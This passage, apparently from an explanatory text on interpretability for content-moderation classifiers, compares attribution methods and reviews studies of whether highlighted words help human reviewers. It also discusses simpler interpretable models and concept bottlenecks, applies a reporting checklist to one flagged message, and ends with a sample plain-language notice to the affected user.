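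SHAP, a second method, agreed with Integrated Gradients on the direction of only 11 of the 20 words with the strongest average scores, positive or negative. Coin tosses would match at least 11 words 41 percent of the time. SHAP covered only one seed, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between training runs, but a clinician would have no good reason to treat either list as evidence about a patient.

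The advantage in accuracy was also small. Over the 240 decisions (48 transcripts and five seeds), the most accurate classifier was right 199 times and the ordinary one 194 times, an average difference of one transcript per test of 48. A clinic that had to justify individual results could reasonably give up that advantage for rankings that at least respond in the right direction. It would still need better evidence before showing the rankings to patients.

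Rankings have done better on narrower tasks. An operator or auditor of a moderation system can use the scores of group words to choose which comments to examine, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, even if those scores don't explain any single decision.

### Whether highlighted words help reviewers

Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which most people do little better than chance. Showing them highlighted words without the classifier's prediction improved their accuracy slightly. Showing them the prediction improved it by more than 20 percent in relative terms, because the classifier was much more accurate than they were.

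When people and the classifier are about equally accurate, highlights seem to add less. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this by having people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. People did better with the classifier's help than without it, but showing them explanations didn't improve their results over showing only the classifier's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

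That effect is easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 messages and 850 of those flags are correct. Without highlights, reviewers uphold 80 percent of the correct flags and 50 percent of the wrong ones. With highlights, they uphold 90 percent of the correct flags and 60 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags upheld | 680 | 765 |
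| Wrong flags upheld | 75 | 90 |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 75.5% | 82.5% |

The reviewers' accuracy improves by 7 points, but 15 more people wrongly lose their cases. If the review is meant to catch the classifier's mistakes, the highlights have made the review worse.

Highlights can also lower people's accuracy, as they did when Zafar and colleagues asked annotators to label film reviews. Those annotators were judging the reviews, not the classifier, so a moderator deciding an appeal might react differently.

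Evidence from other kinds of data supports the same conclusion. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In another experiment, people who saw a simple, transparent model could predict its output better but were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A reviewer mainly needs to recognise a model's errors, which is a different skill from understanding how it behaves. A simple precaution would be to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the label or the highlights.

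### A simpler classifier as the alternative

The practical case for rankings is strong when the stakes of each use are low. Leave-one-out takes little compute, works on closed models that return probabilities, and can catch gross errors. If the top-ranked word in a flagged message were the school's name, a reviewer would suspect a fault and could confirm it by testing a few edited versions of the message. Even if only one in ten odd rankings leads to a real fault, checking them is probably worth the operator's time.

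The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining complex ones. Any explanation simpler than the model is bound to be wrong somewhere, as Jacovi and Goldberg also note, and the person affected by the decision can't tell where. Rudin also disputes that complex models are necessarily more accurate, especially when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful measurements.

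The fraud filter with the logit $-2 + 6\cdot\text{wire} + 3\cdot\text{urgent}$ is a model of this kind. The formula is the explanation, so nobody needs to delete words to find out what the filter does. This avoids the problems of broken sentences, sampling noise and disputes over value functions. Retraining can still change the coefficients, but anyone can see the change in the formula.

The argument is harder to apply to text. A model that adds up word weights gives "killing" the same weight in a threat as in "this queue is killing me". Adding weights for pairs of words helps, but recognising most jokes and veiled threats this way would take more terms than anyone could read. For simple spam or documents with a fixed format, the accuracy lost by using a simpler model may be small enough to accept. A company that claims it needs a neural network should be able to show how much accuracy a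 simpler model would lose on the company's data.

A compromise is what researchers call a concept bottleneck, in which the decision depends only on a few concepts with names. A language model might answer three yes-or-no questions about a message, and a short formula could combine the answers:

$$z = -5 + 3\cdot\text{names a target} + 4\cdot\text{mentions serious harm} - 4\cdot\text{is a joke}$$

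If the language model's third answer is that the message about lunch is not a joke, the logit is 2 and the probability of "threat" is 0.88. If the answer is that it is a joke, the logit is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The sender can see that the decision depended on this answer and dispute it, which is much easier than disputing a score of 0.77 for "kill". But the language model's answers are unexplained, so the sender can tell which one is wrong but not why the model got it wrong.

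Sarpong and Commey warn that providers can shape explanations to mislead, which is another reason for caution when the explanation comes from the company whose decision is in dispute.

### A checklist for one moderation decision

Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who uses a ranking report ten things about it. The first three items specify the question, the next four the method, and the last three the evidence. The table applies them to the message about lunch, using the earlier invented leave-one-out scores and more invented results for items 8 and 9.

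| Item | Report for the message about lunch |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Encoder fine-tuned on labelled chat messages; probability of "threat" |
| 2. Features and display | Whole words; all nine scores, with their signs |
| 3. Reference | The same message with one word missing |
| 4. Meaning of absence | The word is deleted and nothing replaces it |
| 5. Sampling | Each word deleted once; no combinations |
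| 6. Mathematical guarantees | A word that never matters scores zero; the scores need not add up to the output |
| 7. Approximation | None; ten runs, no random seed |
| 8. Sanity check | The ranking changes when the classifier's weights are random |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Deleting the top word lowers the probability by 0.77; "kill" ranks first in five retrained copies, but the order below "you" varies |
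| 10. Known weaknesses | Broken grammar; redundant words; rankings that change with retraining |

Item 6 helps prevent the common mistake of reading scores as percentage shares. The nine scores add up to 1.11, which is more than the probability of 0.91, so a score of 0.77 does not mean "kill" is responsible for 77 percent of the prediction. Item 9 adds little evidence, because the fall of 0.77 only repeats the score. A better check would be to replace "kill" with "thank", which keeps the sentence grammatical. If the probability stayed high, the original fall would have been due more to the damaged sentence than to the missing word.

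Sarpong and Commey's examples show that the report can be short. One covers a credit-risk model with 14 features and ends with a warning that two of them, income and debt-to-income ratio, have a correlation of 0.71. The checklist doesn't set a minimum score for any test, so a company could complete it even for a poor ranking, but a reader who understands the checklist can see the ranking's weaknesses.

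That person is unlikely to be the author of the post. Sarpong and Commey wrote the list for studies that report attributions, so it has no line for the threshold, the rule the post broke or the part a human played in the decision. A platform could use the completed list as a record for auditors and send the author something much plainer:

> Our software flagged your message as a possible threat of violence, which our rules forbid. It estimated the probability of a threat at 0.91, and it flags anything above 0.5. Without the word "kill", the estimate would have been 0.14, too low to flag. Deleting any other single word would not have changed the result. A moderator then read the message and removed it because it says you will kill the person you are writing to. If you meant it as a joke, you can appeal, and someone else will read the whole conversation.

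The statements about the software come directly from running it, and they remain true even if the ranking is a poor guide to how the classifier works in general. The moderator supplies the reason for the removal. Without a moderator, the platform could truthfully report the probability and the effect of the word "kill", but it would still have to explain to the author why the message broke the rule. An explanation written by a language model would help only if it matched the actual grounds for removal.

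The platform should leave out the order of the lower-ranked words, which could easily change with retraining. It should also avoid telling the author that the software took "kill" literally, or that the message would have been acceptable if worded differently. If the author asks whether "I will end you" would have been flagged too, someone has to run that message through the classifier.
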